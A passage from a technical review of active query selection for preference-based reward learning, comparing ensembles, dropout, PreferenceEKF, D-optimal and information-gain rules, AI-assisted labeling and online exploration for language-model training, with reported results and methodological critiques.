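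Engineers therefore replace the posterior with a few plausible models and measure how much their predictions differ. This helps to choose queries only if the first premise holds, that a model's estimated uncertainty is higher where its predictions are more likely to be wrong.

### Ensembles, dropout and filtering

An ensemble consists of several networks that learn the same task from different random initial parameters. Each member often gets its own bootstrap sample, made by drawing n labels with replacement from the n available, which leaves out about 37% of them. Members should agree where the labels determine the answer and disagree elsewhere. The drawback is the compute needed to train every member.

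Dropout needs only one network. At each training step, the program switches off randomly chosen units in the network, often around 30% of them. It keeps doing this when making predictions and measures uncertainty by how much the predictions vary as different units are switched off. This takes little computation, but the engineer fixes the percentage in advance, so predictions can keep varying even after there are enough labels to determine the answer.

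PreferenceEKF, the method proposed in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, keeps a normal posterior but over far fewer numbers.

1. Train the network on a few labels, eight in the main experiments, and save 200 snapshots of its parameters along the way.
2. Find the 200 directions that best describe how the snapshots differ. Every parameter setting the method considers then has the form θ = Az + θ*, where θ* is the final snapshot, the columns of A are the directions and z is a list of 200 unknown numbers.
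3. Give z a normal prior with mean zero.
4. After each answer, update the mean and covariance of z with an extended Kalman filter, which treats the predicted probability as a straight-line function of z near the current estimate.
5. Draw 100 values of z, turn each into a full network, and compute the information gain from their predictions.

The update in step 4 is similar to the one for linear models. Let g be the gradient of the score gap with respect to z, p the predicted probability of choosing A, and V the noise variance. If y is 1 when the person chooses A and 0 otherwise, the mean μ changes to

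μ + K(y − p), where K = p(1 − p)Σg / (p²(1 − p)²gᵀΣg + V)

The quantity gᵀΣg is the variance of the score gap, just as xᵀΣx is in a linear model. A network with 17 inputs and two layers of 64 units has about 5,400 parameters, so its full covariance matrix would have 29 million entries, compared with 40,000 in the matrix for z.

Eight labels determine the 200 directions, and the filter assigns no uncertainty to any other direction. The researchers also set V by hand, at 0.07. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the answer to a 50/50 query has a variance of 0.25, so the filter treats it as at least three and a half times as informative as it should. They report that the method was sensitive to such settings. With a wide prior and a small V, it overfitted after a few queries, and with a narrow prior and a large V, it barely learned.

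### Tests on games and simulated robots

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues used an ensemble of three networks to choose queries. They generated ten times as many pairs of clips as they needed and queried the pairs on which the networks' predictions varied most, a rule they called a crude approximation. To test it, they repeated the training with random queries, using 700 simulated labels for each robot task and 5,500 for each Atari game. By Gleave and Irving's reading, choosing by variance improved performance in about three quarters of the tasks. It made performance worse in some of the others. The simulated labels always favored the clip with the higher true reward, so noisy labels cannot explain these failures.

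In *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023) compared ensembles and dropout on recorded behavior. They first found that many standard tasks cannot test a reward model, because a policy trained with every reward set to zero did about as well as one trained on the true rewards. The table shows results for five tasks where the rewards mattered. A score of 100 matches a policy trained on the true rewards, and 0 matches random behavior. Each score is an average of three runs.

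| Task | Random selection | Ensemble, disagreement | Ensemble, information gain | Dropout, disagreement | Dropout, information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small maze | 78 | 94 | 89 | 88 | 61 |
| Medium maze | 72 | 86 | 71 | 53 | 44 |
| Running robot | 96 | 114 | 101 | 84 | 92 |
| Merging traffic | 110 | 89 | 92 | 86 | 84 |
| Kitchen robot | 80 | 105 | 159 | 49 | 65 |

Ensemble disagreement beat random selection on four tasks and did worse on merging traffic, although Shin and colleagues write in their discussion that it won on all five. Dropout usually did worse than random selection. The gains from ensembles are less reliable than they look, because a few unusual runs produced much of the difference. When the researchers used an average that gives less weight to extreme runs, the ensembles' advantage fell from 15 points to one in the medium maze and from 18 to two for the running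 robot, though it grew for the kitchen robot. Dropout also did better than ensembles when the researchers trained the final policy with a different algorithm.

The experiments with PreferenceEKF evaluated the reward model directly. On 12 simulated tasks, each method began with the same eight labels and then received 60 more for pairs selected from a pool of 150,000. The researchers tracked the probability each model assigned to held-out answers and compared the areas under the learning curves, using 12 random seeds. The table shows the improvement from selecting queries by information gain instead of at random. Laplace is the Laplace approximation applied to the trained network, and the last-layer method samples only the final layer's parameters by Markov chain Monte Carlo.

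| Method | Gain over random selection | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of five | 0.12 | < 0.001 |
| Laplace | 0.04 | 0.011 |
| Last-layer sampling | 0.03 | < 0.001 |
| PreferenceEKF | 0.01 | 0.077 |
| Dropout | −0.02 | 0.825 |

Choosing queries helped the ensemble most, but PreferenceEKF with chosen queries still finished 0.05 ahead of it. PreferenceEKF gained only 0.01 from choosing queries, so it did better with random queries than the ensemble did with chosen ones. In these tasks, using a better model helped more than choosing better queries. PreferenceEKF was also about five times as fast as the ensemble, partly because it learns from each label once, while the ensemble retrains on all of them. However, policies trained on each method's rewards performed about equally well.

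Adikari, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *LEMUR*, trained simulated robots to balance the preferences of several simulated teachers. They normally chose queries at random, but on one running task they also tried picking the most uncertain pairs of clips, measured by entropy, from a pool ten times as large as they needed. This was consistently but only modestly better than random selection over five seeds. Clip length mattered more. With 300 queries per teacher, the robot learned faster at first from single-step clips, but eventually behaved better with 50-step clips.

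Unlike people, simulated teachers need no time to watch a clip. Christiano and colleagues found that, beyond a certain clip length, the time people took to judge clips grew roughly in proportion to their length, so longer clips may reduce the number of labels without reducing the hours of work.

Disagreement among reward networks can also guide what a robot does before anyone compares its behavior. In *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Liang, Shu and colleagues (2022) rewarded a robot for trying actions on which three reward networks disagreed. With 5,000 labels, this raised its average success at unlocking a door from 66% to 80%, but the standard deviation across five runs was about 40 percentage points. The method changes which clips are available to compare, so these results do not show how well disagreement ranks them.

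### The cold-start problem

Before an ensemble has been trained on any labels, its members disagree only because they started with different random parameters. Choosing queries by disagreement at this stage is little better than choosing at random, and takes more computation. Most projects therefore begin with some random queries, but it is hard to know how many to use.

Shin and colleagues tried 25, 50 and 100 initial queries on the running robot. Selecting queries by ensemble disagreement beat random selection each time, by the most at 50. They suggest that 25 labels were too few to train an ensemble whose disagreement was informative, while 100 were enough to train a good reward model without further selection. With only one task and three seeds, the exact numbers mean little, but the pattern shows how short the period in which disagreement is useful can be. In their standard setup for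 this task, 50 of the 200 labels came from initial random queries, so a selection rule could improve only the other 150.

The number of initial labels needed also depends on the model. PreferenceEKF used eight for its main experiments but 150 for tasks in which the reward model took images as input. It can also start with none by using random directions instead of those found from snapshots. When tested this way, it still predicted held-out answers better than the other methods.

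The problem remains with a pretrained language model. Its features are already useful, but the final layer, which turns them into a score, still starts with random parameters.

### Gleave and Irving's test on a language model

Gleave and Irving started with a 417-million-parameter model from DeepMind's Gopher family that had been trained to predict web text. To make each member of their ensemble, they copied this model, replaced its final layer with a randomly initialized one that outputs a score, and trained the whole network on human comparisons. They trained each member on its own random half of the labels, counting each label twice.

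The pool contained 92,858 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts, with labels that people had already provided. For each query, the program drew 16 comparisons at random and revealed the label of the one that scored highest, until it had used 4,096 labels. The researchers compared random selection with three rules:

- **Uncertainty sampling** chose the pair whose predicted answer was closest to 50/50.
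- **Variance** chose the pair on which the members' predicted probabilities varied most.
- **Thompson sampling** picked one member at random and chose the candidate to which that member gave the highest score.

Over five random seeds, none of the rules did significantly better than random selection. The result was the same with 1,024 labels and on a separate set of comparisons between news article summaries. The Thompson sampling result is the least surprising, because that rule favors high scores rather than uncertain ones.

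The experiment could easily have missed a selection rule that added one or two points of accuracy. Trained on the whole pool of nearly 93,000 labels, the same model agreed with people on only 62% of the Reddit test comparisons (95% confidence interval ±3 points), about 12 points better than guessing. The results are strong evidence against a large benefit on this dataset, but weaker evidence against a small one.

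To find out whether the uncertainty estimates were at fault, Gleave and Irving trained a model on all the human labels and treated its predictions as the true probabilities. They drew simulated answers from those predictions and trained new ensembles on part of the data. Because they knew the true probability for every pair, they could measure each ensemble's error with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard way to compare two sets of probabilities.

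They then ranked the pairs by error and by disagreement and measured the correlation between the two rankings, where 1 would mean identical orders and 0 would mean no relationship. The correlation was 0.25 for an ensemble of three and 0.36 for an ensemble of 42, the best they found. At 0.36, disagreement explains only 13% of the variation in the error rankings. Giving ensemble members different labels made no significant difference.

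Selecting pairs by disagreement should help somewhat even if disagreement is only weakly correlated with error. If both followed a bell curve, the pair with the most disagreement out of 16 would have an error about 0.7 standard deviations above average at a correlation of 0.36, or 0.5 at a correlation of 0.25, compared with 1.8 for a perfect ranking. This calculation is rough, and the pair with the largest error is not always the most informative.

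### Why good calibration is not enough

Gleave and Irving's models were well calibrated, which means that when they gave one summary a 70% chance of being chosen, people chose it about 70% of the time. A well-calibrated model can still be unable to identify its own errors, because calibration describes the average over many predictions, while an acquisition rule has to compare individual pairs.

Suppose a model predicts a 70% chance that the first option is preferred in each of 2,000 pairs. For 1,000 of the pairs, the true probability is 70%. For the other 1,000, it is 90% for half the pairs and 50% for the rest, which also averages 70%. The model is perfectly calibrated on both groups, but every prediction in the second group is wrong by 20 points. If all the members of an ensemble predict 70% for every pair, their disagreement is zero, so selecting queries by disagreement would not favor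 the second group.

A model that gives every pair a 50% chance is also perfectly calibrated if the better option appears first half the time, though it has learned nothing about what people prefer. PreferenceEKF had the lowest calibration error of the five methods, yet it gained much less from choosing its queries than the ensemble did. To test the first premise, researchers have to compare disagreement with error on individual pairs, as Gleave and Irving did.

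### Why choosing queries did not help

Gleave and Irving suspect that the members of their ensemble were too similar. Each began as a copy of the same pretrained model, so if that model had not learned to recognize a certain kind of factual error, the members would probably all overlook it and agree. They describe a trade-off in which staying close to the pretrained model reduces both the number of labels needed and the differences that reveal uncertainty. The networks in Christiano and colleagues' ensemble had no shared pretraining.

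*Helping or Herding?* (2023) supports part of this explanation. The study pretrained several language models separately and turned each into a reward model. These ensembles were more diverse than ensembles made from a single pretrained model, and they generalized better. But all the members still agreed on many responses that exploited flaws in the reward models, so a shared starting point doesn't explain every shared mistake. The study tested how well ensembles resist such exploitation, so it doesn't show whether greater diversity would reduce the number of labels needed.

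Reward models in an ensemble can share most of their parameters to save compute. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) describes ten reward models that use one copy of the language model Gemma 2B and differ only in their final layers, which have 2,048 trainable parameters each, so the ensemble is hardly larger than a single model. But if the shared network gives two responses the same features, each model must give both responses the same score, regardless of its final layer.

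Another possibility is a larger ensemble, and Gleave and Irving suggest that thousands of members might be enough. If the correlation kept rising at the same rate each time the ensemble doubled in size, it would reach about 0.5 with 1,000 members. But adding members mainly makes the estimate of disagreement among such models more precise, and it cannot reveal mistakes that they all make. Training 1,000 copies would also take a great deal of compute. Gleave and Irving propose hypermodels, which imitate a large ensemble by generating a network's parameters from random numbers. Epistemic neural networks also produce varied predictions without separate copies of the whole model, while last-layer approximations estimate uncertainty only in the final layer's weights.

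Answer noise is another possible explanation. Some summaries are clearly better than others, but many pairs are nearly tied, so noise varies widely across the pool. Gleave and Irving think uncertainty sampling failed because it would have favored pairs with unpredictable answers. This explanation is less convincing for the variance rule, which measures disagreement between members rather than the noise they all predict.

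Information gain might have done better, but they did not test it. In the PreferenceEKF experiments, information gain was the only rule that did at least as well as random selection for all five ways of estimating uncertainty. When the researchers chose queries by disagreement or entropy, neither PreferenceEKF nor last-layer sampling improved on random selection. The choice of rule can therefore matter even when the uncertainty estimates stay the same. However, Shin and colleagues found that ensemble disagreement beat information gain on three of their five tasks. Their simulated labels contained no noise, which removed information gain's main advantage.

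The pool may also have been too uniform. If most comparisons are about equally informative, no rule can do much better than random selection, however accurate its uncertainty estimates. Gleave and Irving note that judging summaries is a narrow task compared with judging open-ended conversation. Later results are consistent with this, since Zhao and Jun found that several active methods beat random selection on Anthropic's chatbot comparisons. But Zhao and Jun trained only linear weights on fixed features, so the difference may be due to the model rather than the pool.

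Gleave and Irving propose a more direct test that measures how well any selection rule could do on their summaries. Since all the labels are already available, researchers could repeatedly add whichever one most improved accuracy on held-out comparisons. If even this method barely beat random selection, better uncertainty estimates would not help on this pool.

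## Choosing stored response pairs to label for language models

A developer can easily generate two responses to each of 100,000 prompts, but must then choose which pairs people should compare. Gleave and Irving trained ensembles of whole language models and found no benefit from choosing pairs on which the models disagreed. Several later methods estimate uncertainty only in the network's last layer, so the formulas for several unknown weights can be used again.

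### Treating the last layer as a linear model

Just before its last layer, a language model represents a prompt and response as a list of a few thousand features. If those features stay fixed, a reward model is a linear model with one unknown weight per feature. With 4,096 features, the covariance matrix has about 17 million entries and takes up 67 megabytes. Zhao and Jun used this approximation in their experiments on chatbot responses.

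*Active Learning for Direct Preference Optimization* (Kveton, Li and colleagues, 2025) extended it to policies trained by DPO, which have no separate reward model. The paper assumes that the policy is log-linear, so the probability of a response is proportional to exp(u · φ), where φ is the response's feature vector and u holds the unknown weights. As before, let x be the difference between the feature vectors of responses A and B, and p the predicted probability that a person prefers A.

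1. Dividing the probability of A by that of B cancels the rescaling constant, so log(π(A)/π(B)) = u · x.
2. Call the same log ratio under the starting model b. The DPO formula then becomes p = σ(β(u · x − b)).
3. Each of the two differentiations in the Fisher information produces a factor of βx, so one answer provides β²p(1 − p)xxᵀ.

This is the linear model's formula multiplied by β², so the D-optimal gain is log(1 + β²p(1 − p)xᵀΣx). Before training, the policy is identical to the starting model, so p is 50% for every pair. Uncertainty sampling then cannot rank the pairs, but D-optimal selection can still rank them by their features.

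The log-linear assumption only roughly fits language models, which write a response one word or part of a word at a time and compute new features at each step. Kveton and colleagues use a single feature vector for the whole response when they choose pairs, then train the language model itself on those pairs in the usual way.

### Active selection for DPO

Their algorithm works as follows.

1. Set H = γI, where I is the identity matrix and γ is a positive constant. H stands in for Σ⁻¹.
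2. Fit the weights u to the labels so far.
3. For each unlabeled pair, compute v = β√(p(1 − p)) x.
4. Ask a person about the pair with the largest vᵀH⁻¹v, which is also the pair that most increases the log determinant of H.
5. Add vvᵀ to H and return to step 2 until the budget runs out.
6. Train the language model by DPO on the chosen pairs.

To save time in their experiments, Kveton and colleagues refitted the weights only when the number of labels reached a power of two, or 12 times for 4,096 labels. They also scored 256 randomly chosen candidates at each step instead of the whole pool.

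They prove that, with high probability, the largest error in β(u · x) for any pair in the pool shrinks in proportion to d/√n, ignoring logarithmic factors, where d is the number of features and n is the number of labels. The proof assumes log-linear policies, answers that follow the DPO formula, and limits on the size of the features, the weights and b. Because the algorithm labels each pair only once, the proof also assumes the pool is diverse enough to always contain an unused pair that is as informative, to within a factor κ, as asking again about a used one. The paper derives no upper limit for κ.

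With 4,096 features and 4,096 labels, d/√n is 64, but the assumptions already keep the error below 2β. Reducing d/√n to 1 would take almost 17 million labels. The theorem shows that the error eventually disappears as labels are added, but it gives little information about the error with a realistic number of labels and does not compare the method with random selection.

*Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation* (Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues, 2024) describes a pool in which random selection does badly because only one question provides information about a particular feature. If there are 1,000 questions, 1,000 random queries would include that one about once, while an optimal design would use half the queries on it. Before any answers arrive, the paper's method calculates how often to ask each question. This is possible because its log determinant leaves out p(1 − p), the only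 part that depends on the answers.

Kveton and colleagues first tested their algorithm on data that fit its assumptions. They turned each of two collections of labeled images into 65,536 comparisons with 384 features, and simulated the answers with a logistic model. They compared the algorithm with random selection, a D-optimal rule that omits p(1 − p), and a rule that picks the largest predicted score gap. Its maximum error was never larger than theirs, and with larger budgets it outperformed them all on every measure.

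A second version did better still, matching random selection's lowest maximum error with less than a quarter as many pairs. However, this version uses all 65,536 labels to estimate the weights before selecting any pairs, so it doesn't reduce the number of labels people have to provide, though it can shorten training when the labels already exist.

The researchers then trained two small language models, Llama-3.2 and Phi-3, on 5,000 pairs from Nectar, a dataset in which GPT-4 ranked the responses. At larger budgets, the version that needs no advance labels was among the best three of the five methods. The pattern was least clear for accuracy, which Kveton and colleagues attribute to many responses being similar in quality. A budget of 4,000 also covers four fifths of the pool, so any two methods would train on mostly the same pairs and have little room to differ.

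### Coverage and moderate score gaps

Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, use the same criterion for reward models and explain that it balances two aims. The factor xxᵀ favors pairs that differ in varied ways and so cover the feature space. The factor p(1 − p) favors pairs with similar scores. Shen, Sun and Ton compare a pair with very different scores to a chess game between a world champion and a beginner, which reveals little about either player.

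The most informative pairs are often those with predicted preferences some way from 50/50. Suppose the score depends on a single feature with a weight of 1, so that the score gap between two responses equals x, their difference in that feature. If p is the predicted probability that the person prefers the higher-scoring response, their choice provides x²p(1 − p) of information about the weight. This is zero for identical responses and peaks at a gap of about 2.4, where p is 92%. A choice at that gap is therefore more informative about the weight than a choice between two nearly equal responses, even though its outcome is more predictable.

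In their experiments, the reward model was a small network that took fixed features from a language model as input. They applied the D-optimal formula to the outputs of the reward model's last hidden layer, which changed each time they retrained it. Each round, they drew 500 prompts with ten stored responses each, and each rule chose 125 to 1,000 pairs from 20,000 candidates.

Shen and colleagues compared eight selection rules on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness prompts, using features from three language models and five random seeds. The rules included random selection, uncertainty sampling, a batch version of information gain and D-optimal selection. Two D-optimal rules, one of which also took earlier labels into account, ranked new responses most accurately and gave the most stable results. Both worked better with small batches and frequent retraining.

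The labels came from existing reward models, so the experiments show how quickly each rule recovers another model's scores. This matters especially for the finding that all the rules improved when they could pair responses to different prompts, because a person might find it hard to compare a recipe with a translation, which a reward model can do easily.

### Using the model's own gradients

*ActiveDPO* (Lin, Verma and colleagues, 2025) drops the assumption of fixed features. It describes each response by the gradient of its DPO score, which measures how the score changes with each model parameter. The vector x is the difference between the gradients of the two responses in a pair, and the rule picks the pair with the largest xᵀV⁻¹x, where V is the sum of xxᵀ over the pairs already chosen. In a linear model the gradient is the feature vector, so this is close to the D-optimal rule, but without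 p(1 − p). The rule therefore does not rank a pair lower for having a highly predictable answer.

A full gradient has as many entries as the model has parameters. Lin and colleagues reduce it by using LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters, and then compressing the gradient to 8,192 numbers by random projection, which roughly preserves the relationships between gradients. Using fewer numbers made the results worse, and using more did not help. They also scale every gradient to the same magnitude, because otherwise a response's length would affect its chance of selection.

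Their theory bounds the error in the score gap for very wide, fully connected networks. They argue that the result should also hold for transformers, the type of network behind current language models, but they do not prove it.

The experiments tested the method with three language models of 2 to 7 billion parameters, on summarizing Reddit posts and writing long answers to questions. In each round, the model wrote three new responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and the rule selected 50 of the resulting 3,000 pairs. Since nobody had compared these new responses, a reward model trained on human labels supplied the preference labels.

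Lin and colleagues report that their rule consistently led to higher average rewards than random selection and two other active methods, although all the methods had similar final results in one test. The same reward model labeled the pairs and scored the final language models, so the results measure how well each language model learned that reward model's preferences. One of the compared methods did not generate new responses between rounds, which may partly explain its disadvantage.

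In another experiment, they fine-tuned one language model on two different sets of examples, then trained both versions on each of three preference datasets. One dataset gave the best win rate for one version and the worst for the other. Labels on stored pairs chosen to suit the current model may therefore be less useful for training its successor.

### Why batches repeat themselves

Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*, tested selecting pairs by information gain on the Reddit summaries that Gleave and Irving had used, and found it no better than random selection. They attribute this partly to choosing pairs in batches, which can fill with near-copies. The pool's 92,858 comparisons involve about 14,000 posts, and only about 70% of the posts in each batch chosen by information gain were distinct.

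Ideally, one would calculate the information gain of the whole batch, but this requires the probability of every possible pattern of answers, and a batch of 100 pairs has about 10³⁰. Faster approximations exist, but Melo and colleagues consider them too slow for language models.

The log determinant avoids this problem. Let s be p(1 − p)xᵀΣx for a given pair. Choosing k copies of the pair gains log(1 + ks) in total, while choosing k equally informative but unrelated pairs gains k log(1 + s). If s is 1, four copies gain 1.61 and four unrelated pairs gain 2.77. A rule that scored each pair separately would give both batches 2.77. Lin and colleagues update V after every pick to discourage repeats in this way. The effect is weak when each label adds little information. If s is 0.01, four copies gain 0.0392 and four unrelated pairs gain 0.0398.

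Shen and colleagues use a shortcut that gives up some of this protection. They score each candidate pair by how much the determinant for the whole candidate set depends on it, then take the highest-scoring pairs. Suppose the two responses differ only in length in 98 of the pairs, and only in tone in two other pairs that are identical to each other. The shortcut would fill a batch of two with both tone pairs, because each is rare in the candidate set. Choosing one pair at a time and updating the matrix after each choice would give one pair of each kind.

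Melo and colleagues keep information gain but add a second term, which rewards prompts unlike those already chosen. They call the method BAL-PM. Its score is the information gain plus a constant times

log D − ψ(n + 1)/d

D is twice the distance from the prompt to one of its nearest neighbors in the whole dataset, n is the number of chosen prompts within D/2 of the prompt, d is the number of features, and ψ is a function that behaves much like a logarithm. Isolated prompts score highest, and each pick lowers the scores of similar prompts. Within a batch, the program only has to update n, so it can choose many pairs without retraining. Melo and colleagues estimated the information gain with an ensemble of small networks that share the features of one frozen language model.

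On the Reddit data, BAL-PM needed 33% fewer labels than random selection to predict people's choices equally well, as measured by log-likelihood. On news summaries, which were not in the training pool, it needed 68% fewer. The reduction on Reddit was almost the same with language models of 70 and 140 billion parameters. BAL-PM also beat three rules that add randomness to information gain to reduce repeats, and both terms in its score contributed to its performance.

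These results are stronger evidence than those from simulated answers because people provided all the labels. But the pool averaged more than six comparisons per post, which gave BAL-PM many repeats to avoid. It would probably save fewer labels in a pool with one pair per prompt. The added term also does not take the responses into account, so a batch could still repeatedly compare short summaries with long ones across different posts. Melo and colleagues warn that the method could favor nonsensical prompts because they are unlike the others, and they did not test whether the better preference models lead to better language models.

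### Letting an AI label the easy pairs

Instead of leaving the other pairs unlabeled, a project can have an AI label them. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, use people mainly to correct the AI's likely mistakes:

1. GPT-4o labels every pair, and a reward model learns from those labels.
2. A program ranks the pairs by how strongly the reward model agrees with GPT-4o's label.
3. The program trusts the labels with the strongest agreement and reverses those with the strongest disagreement. People label pairs with milder disagreement.
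4. A new reward model learns from the trusted labels and the human ones, with each human label counted four times. The training data leaves out many doubtful AI labels.
5. After several rounds on a quarter of the data, the final reward model labels the whole dataset.

People labeled roughly 9,700 (6%) of Anthropic's chatbot comparisons and 6,500 (7%) of the Reddit comparisons. The reward model's accuracy rose from 74.7% to 89.6% on the first dataset and from 78.8% to 88.0% on the second. The researchers then trained language models by DPO on the finished datasets. Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared each model's responses from before and after this training, and the table shows how often it preferred the later ones.

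| Training labels | Chatbot comparisons | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, plus human labels for random pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| RLTHF | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| All "human" labels, after changes by a reward model | 55.7% | 60.2% |
| All original human labels | 51.0% | 59.4% |

Some of the "human" labels in these experiments came from a model. Xu and colleagues first trained a reward model on all the original labels, then reversed every label that conflicted with its predictions, which was 25% of the chatbot labels and 20% of the Reddit ones. They used the resulting labels both as the simulated human answers and as the standard for measuring accuracy. They justified this by saying that the original labels contain many mistakes, and in Claude's judgment the last two rows of the table support that claim. But the changes made the answers much easier for another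 reward model to predict, and making them required a complete set of human labels. The experiments therefore do not show that 6% of ordinary, inconsistent human answers would be enough.

They also don't show that choosing the right pairs produced the gain. In a separate test on the chatbot data, Xu and colleagues selected pairs the same way but kept doubtful AI labels and gave human labels no extra weight. After five rounds, accuracy was 75.8%, compared with 75.7% when people labeled nothing and 87.7% with the full method. On the Reddit data, the three figures were 76.0%, 75.2% and 83.7%. Without these two steps, the selected human labels raised accuracy by less than one percentage point, and Xu and colleagues don't mention either step when they describe the random baseline.

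*Skywork-Reward-V2* divides labeling between people and AI models on a larger scale, using the human labels to find where the reward model makes mistakes. For each human-labeled pair that the reward model gets wrong, a program finds up to eight similar pairs for AI models to label. If the reward model is right, the program finds fewer, such as four when the model gave the correct answer a 60% probability and one when it gave 95%. The AI models are shown similar human-labeled examples before labeling. This method relies less on the first premise, that a model's uncertainty tracks its errors, because the human labels reveal some of the errors directly.

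Eight rounds of this produced about a million labeled pairs. An automatic second stage then expanded the dataset to 26 million, so people labeled at most about 4% of it. An 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on the data beat all earlier open reward models on seven benchmarks. That result reflects the whole process, including the size of the dataset, and not just the method of choosing pairs.

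A model trained on a few labels can also label the rest. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) does this with a probe, a small classifier that reads a language model's internal features. In one comparison, human judges preferred a model trained on the probe's labels 76.2% of the time over one trained on 50,000 original labels. The evaluation used only four judges and 250 response pairs across three training setups. Like the RLTHF results, this result suggests that replacing noisy human labels with a model's more consistent ones can sometimes improve training.

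### Correcting an AI's systematic errors

An AI's labels can also be consistent but wrong, and collecting more of them does not average out a shared error. Suppose an AI prefers the longer response in 70% of 100,000 pairs, but people who label 1,000 of those pairs prefer it in only 60%. The difference is an estimate of the AI's bias, which the developer can subtract from the result for the full dataset.

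Two recent methods apply this idea to preference training. The one in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) did better than simply mixing human and AI labels. *ABC-Align* (2026) reports that its method had the largest advantage when trusted labels were scarcest. But it also cites a 2025 proof that if the AI judge is no more accurate than the model it judges, no unbiased correction can reduce the number of trusted labels needed by more than half, however many AI labels are available.

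Corrections of this kind are harder to combine with active selection. *A Statistical Framework* assumes that the human-labeled and AI-labeled data have the same distribution of prompts. If people label only the pairs on which the AI is likely to be wrong, its error rate on those pairs will overstate its error rate on the rest. A developer can avoid this by setting aside some human labels for randomly chosen pairs, or by choosing pairs with known probabilities and giving more weight to those that were less likely to be chosen.

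## Choosing responses to compare during language model training

A pool of stored response pairs goes out of date as a language model improves, because the model stops writing responses like the worst ones in the pool. In online training, the current model writes several new responses to each prompt, the acquisition rule picks two for a person to compare, and the model learns from the answer before the next batch. With 16 responses to a prompt, the rule has 120 possible pairs to choose from.

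Three studies from 2026 differ on how much the choice of responses to compare matters. Researchers at Google DeepMind matched the results of 200,000 labels with fewer than 20,000. A group at ETH Zurich found that language models trained on the most uncertain pairs were worse than those trained on randomly chosen pairs. A third group found that an established selection rule had no consistent advantage over random selection and took about 20 times as long.

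### Epistemic neural networks

Unlike an ordinary reward model, an epistemic neural network scores a response using an extra input, the epistemic index z. Each value of z stands for one plausible reward model, so the spread of scores across several values measures the network's uncertainty. The simplest example is an ensemble, where z is the number of the member that gives the score.

In *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024) used ten small networks that took fixed features from the language model Gemini Nano as input. A penalty kept each network's parameters near their random starting values so that the ten networks would not converge on the same scores.

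Testing predictions one answer at a time cannot show whether this kind of uncertainty is real. Suppose a model gives each of two possible answers a 50% chance, and a reader answers the same query twice. If the uncertainty is all answer noise, the reader's two answers match half the time. If half the plausible settings give the first option a probability of 0.95 and half give it 0.05, they match about 90% of the time. A useful test must therefore score predictions of several answers together. On such a test, the epistemic network did much better than an ordinary reward model, although the two predicted single answers about equally well.

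For each prompt, Gemini Nano wrote 100 responses. Dwaracherla and colleagues compared random selection with three rules for picking two of them:

- **Boltzmann exploration** favors responses with high scores from a single reward model.
- **Infomax** takes the pair whose predicted choice probability varies most across the ensemble.
- **Double Thompson sampling** draws two ensemble members at random and takes each one's favorite response.

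Double Thompson sampling did best. With about 3,000 labels, it matched what random selection achieved with 30,000. Infomax did very well early on but later fell far behind, possibly because it kept selecting responses that earlier labels had shown to be poor.

A simulated rater supplied noisy labels. If asked the same question twice, it would have repeated its answer only 62% of the time on average. The language model, Gemini Nano, stayed fixed throughout. To measure progress, the researchers had it write 100 responses to each test prompt and kept the one the reward model scored highest.

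### A tenfold saving with a changing language model

Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, applied the idea to a language model that kept learning as labels came in, a nine-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma. They collected one label for each of 200,000 training prompts, in batches of 64.

1. The current policy writes 16 responses to each prompt.
2. An ensemble of 100 members predicts the choice between every two responses.
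3. The program sends the rater the pair whose predicted choice probability varies most.
4. The reward model and the ensemble learn from the 64 answers.
5. The policy learns from the reward model's scores, using the queried pair and the highest- and lowest-scoring of the 16 responses. It then trains on 64 further prompts that need no labels.

Each ensemble member adds the outputs of two small networks to the main reward model's score. One network keeps its random starting parameters, and the other learns from the labels. The fixed networks make the members' scores differ at the start, and training can correct these differences only where there are labels. Together, the added networks increase the number of parameters by less than 5%.

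In one prompt, the task was to classify a comment about drinking water as positive or negative. The pair of responses with the lowest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the pair with the highest was "positive" and "Neutral." A label for the first pair would give the reward model almost no information. If 12 of the 16 responses were "positive" and four were "neutral", the two answers in a random pair would match 60% of the time. Some of the rule's benefit may therefore come from avoiding duplicates.

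The rule in step 3 is infomax, which had fallen behind in the 2024 experiments. It may suit a changing policy better, because an improving policy writes fewer poor responses and the rule therefore wastes fewer labels on them. The study did not test double Thompson sampling, so it cannot show which rule is better in this setting.

With fewer than 20,000 labels, the method reached the same win rate as offline training with 200,000. In offline training, the starting model writes all the responses, and the policy starts learning only after all the labels have been collected.

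### How much of the saving comes from selection

Asghari and colleagues also tested two intermediate methods. Periodic training collects 400 batches, or 25,600 labels, before retraining the policy and using it to write new responses. Online training updates the reward model and the policy after every batch but picks two of the 16 responses at random to compare.

Comparing online training with the full method is the fairest test of selection, since both generate the same number of responses and update equally often. The full method uses a more complex final layer, but the researchers report that such a layer did not help the other methods. Online training did much better than offline training, and choosing pairs by variance improved the results further. Asghari and colleagues call both gains enormous, but their tenfold figure is for the two combined.

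The savings from online updating and from pair selection multiply. Suppose online training with random pairs needed 50,000 labels to match offline training with 200,000. Updating would then reduce the number of labels needed by a factor of 4, and selection would reduce it by a further factor of 2.5. If online training with random pairs needed only 25,000 labels, selection would account for a factor of 1.25.

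Part of the benefit of online training also comes from changes that have little to do with fresh responses. For every 64 labels, the policy trains on 512 ordered pairs, compared with 128 in offline training. Online training also depends on a correction called an affirmative nudge. Normally, if the reward model gives response A a 73% chance of beating response B, the update raises the probability of A and lowers that of B, each with a weight of 0.23. The nudge makes the upward push slightly stronger and the downward push slightly weaker. Without it, performance rose for a while and then collapsed.

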